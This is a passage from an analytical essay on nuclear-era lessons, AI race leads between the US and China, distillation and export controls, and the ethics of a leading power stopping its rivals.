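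By 1949 an attack could have done far more damage, but American officers still doubted that it would win a war. That May a committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the bombers, if they got through, would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee didn't expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing.

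The American lead in number of bombs kept growing after the monopoly ended. In 1950 the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union about five. The United States passed 10,000 in 1959, and the Soviet Union reached that number only around 1970. The Soviet Union was four years behind in building a first bomb and about 11 years behind in building 10,000. But the longer lead was less useful, because by the 1960s the Soviet Union had enough weapons to destroy American cities in return.

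### The offer to give up the monopoly

During the monopoly, the American government proposed international control of atomic energy. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, at first hoped the bomb would help him get his way in negotiations with the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he accepted a more cooperative approach after seeing that the bomb wasn't helping. In January 1946 he set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity company. Oppenheimer drafted much of its report.

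The committee did not think inspections would be enough, so it proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous parts of the industry, including all uranium mining, processing and enrichment (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Countries could still run civilian power plants under licence. The plan would in effect have replaced the American lead with a rough tie, since the authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would suddenly be far ahead if the agreement collapsed.

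The Acheson-Lilienthal report had a serious technical flaw. Oppenheimer hoped that the authority could denature reactor fuel, which means mixing something into it to make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon objected, and nobody has made denaturing work reliably. The report also didn't settle whether the authority would destroy the existing American bombs or keep them. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, so it could not work unless the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated.

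Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch's version, presented in June 1946 and now known as the Baruch Plan, added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which could include atomic attack. He also wanted to stop Security Council members from vetoing such punishment. Under the plan, private companies would keep a larger role in mining and refining.

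The order of the steps was perhaps the biggest problem for the Soviet Union. It would have had to start by letting outsiders survey its uranium and other resources, while the United States would have given up its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped partway through with little loss. By then it might also have known where Soviet mines and factories were.

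Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal five days after Baruch's speech. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. This shifted the risk to the United States, which would have lost its bombs before it could be confident that the Soviet Union wasn't building any.

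In December 1946 ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan couldn't go ahead without Soviet agreement. Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*.

The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan an "early, serious attempt" at control. That seems to describe the work of Oppenheimer and his colleagues, who believed their original plan could work, but it fits the later negotiations less well. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the American government had given up hope of agreement by mid-1946 and kept negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Soviet government also wanted propaganda, and information about the American programme.

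They conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world. News of a Soviet spy ring in early 1946 made Americans less willing to share anything. Both countries continued their own bomb programmes during the talks. A better order of steps might have made the offer fairer, but probably wouldn't have persuaded Stalin to give up a bomb he already wanted.

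Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that proposals normally seen as hopelessly radical can become official policy when people are frightened enough, but that their supporters may have very different motives and soon lose interest. In their account, there was much more muddling through than grand strategy. Officials competed for control of atomic policy, often without basic information, and many citizens believed the country could simply keep a single "atomic secret", although much of the science was already public.

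### The decision against preventive war

Some officials considered using force to keep the monopoly. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were "ruthlessly realistic", it would let only firm allies make atomic weapons and would destroy any other country's ability to make them before that country became a threat. The following year, a military board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini, in the Pacific, wanted Congress to let the president strike first against an enemy preparing an atomic attack. The board's proposal was closer to preemption than to preventive war.

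Truman never adopted a policy of attacking the Soviet programme. The best-known official argument against it is in NSC-68, a strategy paper that State and Defense Department officials wrote for him in April 1950. They thought a surprise attack probably wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces might then take most of Europe and Asia. They also thought many Americans would find such an attack morally repugnant, and that winning this way would make it harder to create a good international order.

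Some of the loudest official calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. That August, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to. Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

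President Eisenhower's government considered preventive war again as the Soviet Union prepared to build fusion bombs. In 1954 Eisenhower formally rejected it, along with any attempt to provoke a war. The United States still had far more weapons, but its leaders now had to worry that even a few Soviet bombs might reach American cities.

Most American leaders expected the nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did, and they discussed preventive war most seriously when the Soviet Union already had a bomb. The United States therefore did not carefully weigh a preventive war during its monopoly and then decide to be patient.

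### What to learn from the monopoly

Russell and von Neumann both thought the United States should use its advantage before the Soviet Union caught up. People who agree with them can point to how close the two countries later came to nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American war plans, described an official estimate from 1961 that carrying out those plans would kill about 600 million people.

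An early war might have killed 30 million people, a guess that allows for fighting across Europe as well as bombing. At that toll, it would have reduced expected deaths if it had removed more than a 5% risk of a later war that killed 600 million. Kennedy thought the risk of war was much higher than 5% in the Cuban missile crisis alone.

But an early war would very probably not have removed the risk. In 1947 the United States had 13 bombs and had sent most of its wartime army home. It would have needed to defeat the Soviet Union, find its atomic sites, and then spend decades stopping it from rebuilding them. Other countries would still have known that a bomb was possible. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

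The US nuclear monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948, which supports the view that the monopoly was never decisive. The bomb may still have made Stalin more cautious, and we can't tell what he would have done without it. The United States might have gained a decisive advantage if it had kept its wartime factories running at full speed and prepared for war from 1945. But that would have been a different monopoly from the one it had, and the Soviet Union would probably have noticed the preparations.

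The case for restraint is better supported, mainly because an attack would have killed millions of people with little chance of achieving its purpose. This was part of the reasoning in NSC-68, and more people could have recognized it at the time if they had known how small the stockpile was. The fact that no nuclear war followed is a weaker argument for restraint, because that was partly luck if Kennedy's estimate was anywhere near right.

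We can't learn much from this history about what a leader should do if it could disarm its rivals quickly and with few deaths. The United States probably couldn't have done that, so the fact that it mostly held back is weak evidence that a more powerful leader would show the same restraint. An attack in 1947 would probably have failed, but that is only weak evidence that every attempt to stop a rival would fail.

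Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing lessons from the outcome of a single case, since one large shock could have changed it. They think more can be learned from how people formed their beliefs and made decisions. The evidence is fairly clear that American leaders overestimated how long their lead would last and often didn't know how strong they were. They had earlier made the opposite mistake with Germany, overestimating a rival that was barely trying to build a bomb.

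The comparison with AI is even weaker for the bomb's military effects. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of retaliating, and they see no obvious point at which this would be true of AI. Private companies develop most AI, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. Outsiders could also detect a nuclear test. American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet bomb within days, but a country that overtakes another in AI may leave no such evidence.

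## How large leads in AI are, and what happens if the leader slows

Developers sell most of their AI models or give them away, so anyone can test what a rival has released. This makes gaps in AI much easier to measure than Soviet progress on the atomic bomb was. In late 2026 the leading American companies were weeks or a few months apart, and the United States was about half a year ahead of China. It is harder to tell how much the companies keep hidden, and whether China would stay as close if it had less to copy.

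### Between companies

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score on Epoch AI's capability index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. No model since has led for nearly as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between then and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Those are changes of model, and the new leading model can come from the same company as the old one. OpenAI took first place with o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and beat its own record with o1 that December. Google passed OpenAI on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI retook the lead 16 days later, according to Epoch AI's dates. OpenAI was therefore ahead for more than six months, although o1 itself led for only a little over three.

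The differences in score are also small. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 156.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 156.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so OpenAI was two to three months ahead. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain. A company that slows alone can lose its place quickly. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is almost as long as the median time at the top.

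### Between countries

Epoch AI's comparisons of Chinese with American models and of open-weight with closed models overlap, because Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their best models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers only cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites another Epoch AI estimate for models released in the second half of 2026.

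| Who is compared | What the figure measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and best American models, 2023–2025 | General ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Best open-weight and best closed models, January–May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and earlier closed models | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
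| China's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | General ability | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure comes from a generous standard. Epoch AI recalculates its scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open model's main score has to be higher, the lag is six months. The generous standard gave an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so open models have recently fallen slightly further behind. On cyber tasks, the lag has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025.

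Percentage differences in scores can show that the gap between American and Chinese AI models is shrinking, but not how long the follower needs to close it. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 by 9.5 points on Epoch AI's index. That was only 6% of the higher score, yet the frontier takes about eight months to rise that far. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual report on the field, seems to contradict the preceding evidence, but it also relies on a percentage. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes its conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses similar figures when it reports that the gap fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

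Rankings can mislead too. Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on an index by the company Artificial Analysis. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that it was ninth by September because American companies had released several new models. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of this difference may come from tests recently added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse.

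### What the releases leave out

Every figure in the table depends on models that outsiders can test. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), thinks the real gap may be widening. He points out in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that American companies have many unreleased models. He has no obvious reason to flatter his competitors, though he may want more computing power for his own company. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models to a public lag of six or seven months gives a total of eight or nine months.

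Public tests may also make the follower look closer to the leader than it is. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. In a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI institutes, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at attacking software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that copying could explain this. A developer that learns from a rival's answers will learn little about hacking if the rival's model usually refuses to help with it.

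### From o1 to R1

Chinese developers may stay close to American ones by making the same discoveries independently or by learning from American work. The best-known test case is the reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI released its first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. DeepSeek released its own, R1, on 20 January 2025, four months after o1-mini and five weeks after o1.

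DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, about halfway between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6) and o1 (142.7). Interpolating between those two models' scores and release dates puts R1 just under three months behind, an unusually short lag. But an improved version of R1 in May still scored slightly below o1. By July, seven months after o1 came out, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 had clearly passed it, so China's lag behind o1 was about average.

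OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't simply train R1 on it and had to work out much of the method itself. But DeepSeek knew from September that the approach worked. If rivals independently rediscover a given idea at a rate of 10% a year, the chance that one does so within four months is about 3%. At a rate of two a year, it is about 50%. So either several developers were already close to building a reasoning model, or OpenAI's announcement helped DeepSeek, or both. We can't determine from the dates alone how much each mattered.

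The idea also took little extra computing power to use once someone had a good ordinary model. DeepSeek built R1 on its own V3 model. On Epoch AI's estimates, R1 took about a fifth more computing power in total than V3 but scored six points higher, equal to about five months of progress at the frontier. People still debate how DeepSeek came so close to o1 with less computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* links this debate to how fast AI software improves.

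R1 is therefore weak evidence that rivals make the same discoveries independently. It is better evidence that a leader can't keep an idea to itself for long if the idea is cheap to implement and customers have seen what it can do.

### Distillation and other ways of following

To distil a rival's model, a developer collects the model's answers to a very large number of problems, along with any visible reasoning. This is cheaper than developing the same skill from scratch because the leader has already paid for the failed attempts.

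On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities" against advanced American models. The Chinese government rejected the accusation, saying that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States wanted a monopoly. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, China now describes bans on distillation as an unfair trade practice.

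The published numbers come mostly from the companies that say others copied them. Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its Claude models and attributed 151 million to a single campaign by Alibaba. In an earlier group of 16 million, about 13 million came from the developer MiniMax, which mainly sought coding skills. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* notes that Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's design. Even if Anthropic's counts are right, they don't measure how much the exchanges improved anyone's model.

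Followers have legal ways to save money too. Developers buy practice tasks and specialised data to train their models, and the sellers often offer the same material to others months later at a much lower price. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem suggests that being "months behind" may partly mean waiting for exclusive deals for this material to end, and need not mean doing worse research.

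The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation narrows the American lead. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the fact that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. Based on how ability has risen with computing power in the past, this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's own experiments with distilling R1, that distillation reduces the lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is very close to the measured lag. ChinaTalk thinks the other ways of following reduce the lead a little more, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation and these other methods.

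If equal multiples of computing power are worth equal amounts of time, a country with $R$ times as much of it as its rival should lead by

$$L = 3.25\,\log_2 R$$

months before any copying. An advantage of 16 times is four doublings, or 13 months. Distillation wins back two of those doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares its effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The estimate of 13 to 14 months is uncertain because nobody has observed how China would progress if it couldn't follow the United States. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* offers a partial check. It estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of about 16 a year by one method and 60 by another. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would then match a given model in about 12 months at the slower rate,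 or 8 at the faster one. Some of the models behind these rates probably learned from others, so the lag without copying would be longer. The wide gap between the two rates also shows that any such estimate is rough.

Another possibility is that Chinese developers use their computers better. ChinaTalk doubts this because a laboratory with more computers can run more experiments, and because American developers can adopt any method that a Chinese developer publishes. If ChinaTalk is wrong, ending the copying would hurt China less than ChinaTalk expects.

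American developers are now making distillation harder. Anthropic reports early evidence that its new protections cut the data people can harvest by 90% to 99%. At OpenAI, testers used to recover a model's hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in less than 1%. But resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

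Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. A developer can't hide the commands its model uses to edit files and run tests, because most of them run on the customer's own computer. A follower can train on those commands without seeing any of the model's reasoning, and can check the resulting code by running it. This may be why Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding, the ability that would matter most if AI took over AI research.

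### The gap in chips

Estimates of the American advantage in computing power vary because they measure different things. The factor of 16 compares what the top laboratories can use, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. The American advantage in chip production is about 50-fold, according to 80,000 Hours. China narrows the gap by using American chips, which will supply about two-thirds of its AI computing power by the end of 2027. Its companies buy some legally, smuggle others, and rent more in foreign data centres.

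The AI Futures Project earlier estimated the American advantage at only five times and the Chinese lag at three to six months. It also found that export controls made computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which handicaps them but does not prevent them from training a good model. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (ChinaTalk, April 2025), Lennart Heim explains that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. Chinese developers can put enough chips into one model to compete but still have too few to serve many customers or run many experiments, so a strong Chinese model does not prove that the controls have failed.

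Renting chips has been the largest gap in the export controls. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried suitcases full of hard drives because sending the data online could have taken months. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of the part suitable for training the most advanced models.

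A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply any foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a small amount of computing power. ChinaTalk expects that, by the end of 2028, China will reach a given level of computing power a little over a month later for every tenth of the computing power rented abroad that the rule stops. The rule would have to stop roughly half of it to cause a six-month delay. Companies could abuse the rule's exception for systems that recommend content, and middlemen may continue to hide their customers.

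A six-month delay in computing power may not delay ability by as much. If China lost all its rented computing power, the American advantage in computing power for advanced training would rise from 16 times to about 24 times. By the formula, that would add about two months to the American lead. This rough calculation suggests that the rule will help the United States less than the title implies, unless the rule also makes copying harder.

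The first signs of delay appeared within weeks. Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and people familiar with the work told Reuters that the release could slip into 2027. They blamed better protection against distillation for part of the existing delay and expected the chip rule to add to it. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but someone familiar with the company expected that gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

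These reports rely on unnamed people, and companies miss deadlines for many reasons. Larger firms may suffer less. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have probably stockpiled many Nvidia chips, although Tencent's president has said publicly that its model training will slow, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Smaller developers need new models to attract the investment they depend on.

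The two kinds of restriction will probably also take effect at different times. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on distillation to slow updates to existing models first. The chip rule should matter more for the long training runs behind new models. Those runs may depend on whether chips from the Chinese company Huawei can replace Nvidia's. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out. Tom's Hardware puts the lag at up to nine months if the restrictions work.

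### If the leader limits its inputs

Amodei's rule that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead assumes that Chinese companies would maintain their speed. If American developers worked at half speed for a year, they would make six months less progress than planned. A lead of 6.5 months would then shrink to half a month if China kept its speed, but would stay at 6.5 months if China also fell to half speed because it had less to copy.

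Anthropic argues for stricter controls because Chinese laboratories stay close through loopholes and distillation, but the same argument makes a slowdown look less risky. In *America First*, mtslive points out that if Chinese developers depend on American models, they can't use those models to get ahead.

ChinaTalk considers two ways for the United States to act without waiting for China. One is to restrict what American developers put into their research, for example by limiting their computing power or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a sizeable part of its lead this way but probably not all of it, mainly because each further step in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so halving developers' computing power doesn't halve the lead.

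The formula gives a rough estimate of the lead that would eventually result, but not of what would happen in the first few months.

| American advantage in computing power | Lead with no copying | Lead if copying closes half the gap | Lead if copying is always worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times (American developers give up half) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
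| 4 times (they give up three-quarters) | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

A follower has less left to learn from the leader as it catches up, so copying should become less useful. That makes the third column seem more realistic than the last. The United States could give up half its computing power and stay ahead on either assumption, but the case for giving up three-quarters is much weaker.

The result would change if China's own supply of chips grew quickly. It also leaves out limits on automated research, because nobody knows how much computing power such research is worth. If AI comes to speed up research greatly, a developer with far more chips could still fall behind a rival by giving up automated research while the rival kept it.

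### If the leader delays its releases

American developers could instead keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. The public would get more time to prepare, but the companies would keep developing more powerful systems internally. ChinaTalk points out that this isn't really slowing down, though it says American regulation may be heading this way.

If American companies waited longer to release their models, followers would have older models to copy. ChinaTalk supposes that following saves China about six months and that American companies delay release by an extra six months. Chinese developers would then be learning from models about six months older. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap would probably stay the same and might grow.

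To see why it might grow, suppose the leader keeps a model private for $h$ months and a follower needs $c$ months to match it after release. Without any copying, the follower would match it $D$ months after the leader built it. The follower uses whichever route is quicker, so the true lead is

$$\min(h+c,\;D).$$

With $h=2$, $c=6.5$ and $D=13$, the leader is 8.5 months ahead. If it waits six months longer before each release, $h$ becomes 8 and its lead rises to 13 months. But outsiders would see the American model in month 8 and the Chinese one in month 13, so the gap they measure would fall from 6.5 months to five. Politicians might use that smaller gap to argue that the policy had failed, even though the lead had grown.

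The calculation assumes that nobody steals the unreleased models. If a spy took one soon after the leader built it, delaying its release would protect nothing. The companies would also lose sales during the delay. ChinaTalk accepts this but doesn't think the money would necessarily go to Chinese developers. Still, customers tired of waiting could turn to free Chinese models, and a company with less income can buy fewer chips.

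Delayed release also works by keeping knowledge from others, much like the hoarding that Kokotajlo described. A policy meant to make AI safer could therefore give a few American companies a larger private advantage over everyone else, including their own government. Outside evaluators could reduce that danger, but only if they saw the models while the companies were still using them in secret.

Neither policy needs China's agreement, which may be hard to get. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) casts doubt on whether a country that has nearly caught up would agree to slow down. In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua says that no company will really slow down, and that each wants the others to do so while it keeps going. But if Chinese developers slow down because they have less to copy,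 that doesn't depend on whether they believe American companies will slow down too.

### How large a lead would be enough

David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* rejects the stronger view that a month of extra speed does more for national security than any safety rule could.

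Losing one month changes the ratios set out earlier only modestly. If AI's abilities double every seven months, losing one month of a 6.5-month lead cuts the leader's advantage from about 1.9 times to 1.7. If they double every four months, it falls from 3.1 times to 2.6. The lost month could matter a great deal if one side were about to gain a crucial ability, but most months are not like that. An American government that thought every month counted would also want to keep its chips from China. Yet 80,000 Hours notes that Sacks himself pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad.

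If each extra month of lead is worth as much as the last, a larger lead is no reason to slow down. Qian expects American politics to work like this. When tests show that China is behind, people point to other things that might help it catch up, such as its engineers, its electricity or the data it collects. Qian argues that "get ahead first" will then become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

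Many of these worries are poorly supported. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones. China's government may be able to collect a lot of data, but only about 1.1% of the text on the web is in Chinese, and Chinese companies rarely share their data with one another. Qian adds that developers now train more on specialised tasks, for which raw data is less useful, and that Chinese laboratories still buy some of the material for this training from abroad.

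Qian's argument doesn't show that every possible lead would be too small, since the United States has never led China by several years in modern AI. Some of the fear is also reasonable, because the measured lag has varied between four and 14 months and no outsider can be sure what either country has kept private. But officials who promise to slow down once they are far enough ahead could say in advance how many months they need and who will measure the lead, because without a number nobody could show that the condition had been met.

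### Leads so far and faster research

So far the figures mostly support the view that rivals will stay close. Leading companies overtake one another within weeks or months, and no country has kept a lead of even two years on Epoch AI's index. However, much of China's closeness seems to come from following others' discoveries. This partly supports Kokotajlo's early argument, because a leader that hid more of its work might roughly double its lead over China. Even then, a 14-month lead would amount to only a factor of 4 to 11 on the doubling times used earlier, far below the factor of 10,000 that Christiano thought a small project would need to outcompete the world.

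All of these gaps measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. The two are equal only if the follower progresses as fast as the leader did. The catch-up time depends on chips, talent and how much new AI speeds up research, so any figure for it is a forecast.

Suppose the United States is 8.5 months ahead, counting unreleased models, when its developers automate AI research and begin to work four times as fast. In the 8.5 months before China does the same, American developers will make as much progress as would have taken them 34 months at their old speed. If China then speeds up in the same way, it will still be 8.5 months behind in calendar time. As long as the Americans keep releasing their models two months after building them, Epoch AI would go on measuring the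 same lag of six or seven months.

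## Whether being ahead creates a duty or a right to stop others

Someone who wants a leader to stop its rivals may be claiming that the leader has a duty to prevent a catastrophe, that it is allowed to coerce them in order to prevent one, or that it has authority over them, so that they ought to obey it.

Suppose a child is drowning, and one person on the beach is a much stronger swimmer than the others. She has a duty to help, and she may also be entitled to take somebody's boat over his objections. But that doesn't give her a lifeguard's authority to set rules for the beach the next day.

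A duty to stop a rival doesn't by itself give the leader a right to use force. A surgeon has a duty to save her patients, but she may not kill a healthy visitor to give five of them his organs. Her duty covers only the means she is entitled to use. If force is the only way to stop a rival, the leader has to show that it is entitled to use force before anyone can claim that it has a duty to do so.

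### Those best able to act

Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Robert Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), argued that our special duties come from other people's dependence on what we do. On either view, a leader that could prevent a catastrophe has a strong duty to try.

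The political philosopher David Miller considers a "capacity principle", which gives the most responsibility to whichever of several possible helpers is most able to put things right. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019) explains his worry that this mixes up how effective someone's help would be with how much of a burden it would be on them. The strongest swimmer may be the most able to save someone from drowning but have a weak heart. Similarly, a developer with a one-month lead may know more about safety than anyone else but lose its lead if it stops to help. One with a two-year lead could stop for a month and lose little, so it has more responsibility under the capacity principle.

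Singer's principle could require a company to go bankrupt if that would prevent a catastrophe. Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, asks much less of rescuers. He mentions a suggestion that they should accept about as much risk as they already run in daily life, for example by driving. He acknowledges that this can leave a "protection gap", in which victims have a valid claim to help and everyone who could help has a valid reason to refuse.

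Having more possible rescuers can make things worse. Miller cites studies in which people were less likely to help a stranger who had collapsed if others were nearby, partly because each could leave it to someone else. Five AI developers could likewise all wait for another to raise the alarm. Miller suggests that either an authority should assign the job or people should share a norm for who does it. "The leader should act" could be such a norm, based on capacity, but he also considers norms based on being nearby and having a historical connection. If a developer is about to release a dangerous system, the government of the country where it operates may have a stronger responsibility than a competitor that is ahead.

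### Leaders who helped create the danger

A leader in a technology race usually contributes to any danger its rivals pose, because they learn from what it does. If distillation helps Chinese AI developers as much as the Institute for Progress estimates, American developers have brought forward any danger from Chinese systems by about six and a half months.

In *Global Justice and Climate Change*, Miller (2008) argues that the principle that polluters should pay to clean up their pollution is sound in ordinary cases, because it discourages pollution and holds people responsible for their effects on others. Members of a team can share this responsibility. By the same reasoning, a leader that helped create a danger has a weaker excuse than a bystander for refusing to help because of the burden. It might have to give rivals its safety methods for free, or pay outsiders to test the rivals' systems.

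The leader's rivals are responsible too, since they decide what to release. But the leader's extra responsibility gives it no authority over them. A chemical company that poisons a river should pay for the clean-up, but that doesn't entitle it to run the other factories on the bank.

### Special responsibilities of great powers

The closest parallel in international relations is the old idea that great powers have special duties. Hedley Bull made these duties part of his definition of a great power in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Besides the state being strong, other states must recognise it as having special rights and duties in keeping order, and its own leaders and people must accept them.

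In *Special Responsibilities* (2012), Mlada Bukovansky and five co-authors develop the idea of responsibilities that belong to only some members of a group, unlike general responsibilities, which belong to all. Dunne's *Distributing Duties and Counting Costs* quotes their definition, which requires that "the allocation" of the duties "is collectively agreed". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, puts different obligations on states with nuclear weapons and states without them. No comparable agreement gives the leading AI developer or country a special responsibility to restrain the others.

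The history of the phrase "special responsibilities" is a reason for caution. Dunne traces it to the 1930s, when European powers described themselves as custodians of weaker peoples. Japan then claimed special responsibilities in East Asia. President Truman told the United Nations that history had given the United States special responsibilities to conserve its strength "and to use it rightly". Walt (2013) observes in *Review of Special Responsibilities* that great powers sometimes use such claims to excuse themselves from rules that weaker states have to follow. An AI leader would be doing this if it told its rivals to stop but carried on itself.

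Governments have also claimed a right to step in without accepting a duty to. In 2001 an international commission proposed a "responsibility to protect" people from mass killing. The International Crisis Group thinks the commission contributed most by replacing talk of a "right to intervene" with talk of a responsibility. But when governments endorsed the idea in 2005, the American ambassador, John Bolton, insisted on weaker wording. According to Dunne, Bolton thought great powers might have a right to intervene but that nothing could oblige them to.

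A duty to intervene can also discourage people from finding out the facts. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, American officials avoided the word "genocide" because using it might have committed them to act. If a leader had to intervene whenever it found that a rival's system was dangerous, it might avoid investigating.

### Preemptive and preventive force

Just-war theory, the branch of ethics about when and how people may fight, usually allows a state to strike first when it is about to be attacked. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer sets three conditions: the enemy clearly intends to do harm, it is actively preparing to do so, and waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thinks Israel's first strike in 1967 met them, when Egyptian forces had massed near its border.

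Walzer rejects preventive war, which is war against a threat that may appear later, such as a rival that is growing stronger. The rival may never attack, but attacking it now will certainly kill people on both sides. David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), adds that any rule must be open to everyone. If states could attack whatever might threaten them in future, each of two rivals could cite the other's fear as a reason to strike first. He makes an exception for states that combine a violent ideology and a violent record with a build-up of weapons, which could cover an aggressive dictatorship but not a careless software company.

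Writers on AI don't always use the terms this way. Katzke and Futerman call an attack on data centres "preemptive" if it comes before the other side has finished building superintelligence. In Walzer's terms it would normally be preventive, because nobody would yet have a weapon, let alone be about to use one. Calling the attack "preemptive" suggests that the hardest part of justifying it is already done.

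The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows how badly preventive force can go. The Bush administration called its policy preemption, but it invaded mainly to stop a future threat. It found no active nuclear programme and no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that the failure would make it nearly impossible to win agreement for another such war. Israel and the United States still used preventive force in June 2025, when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites without UN Security Council approval.

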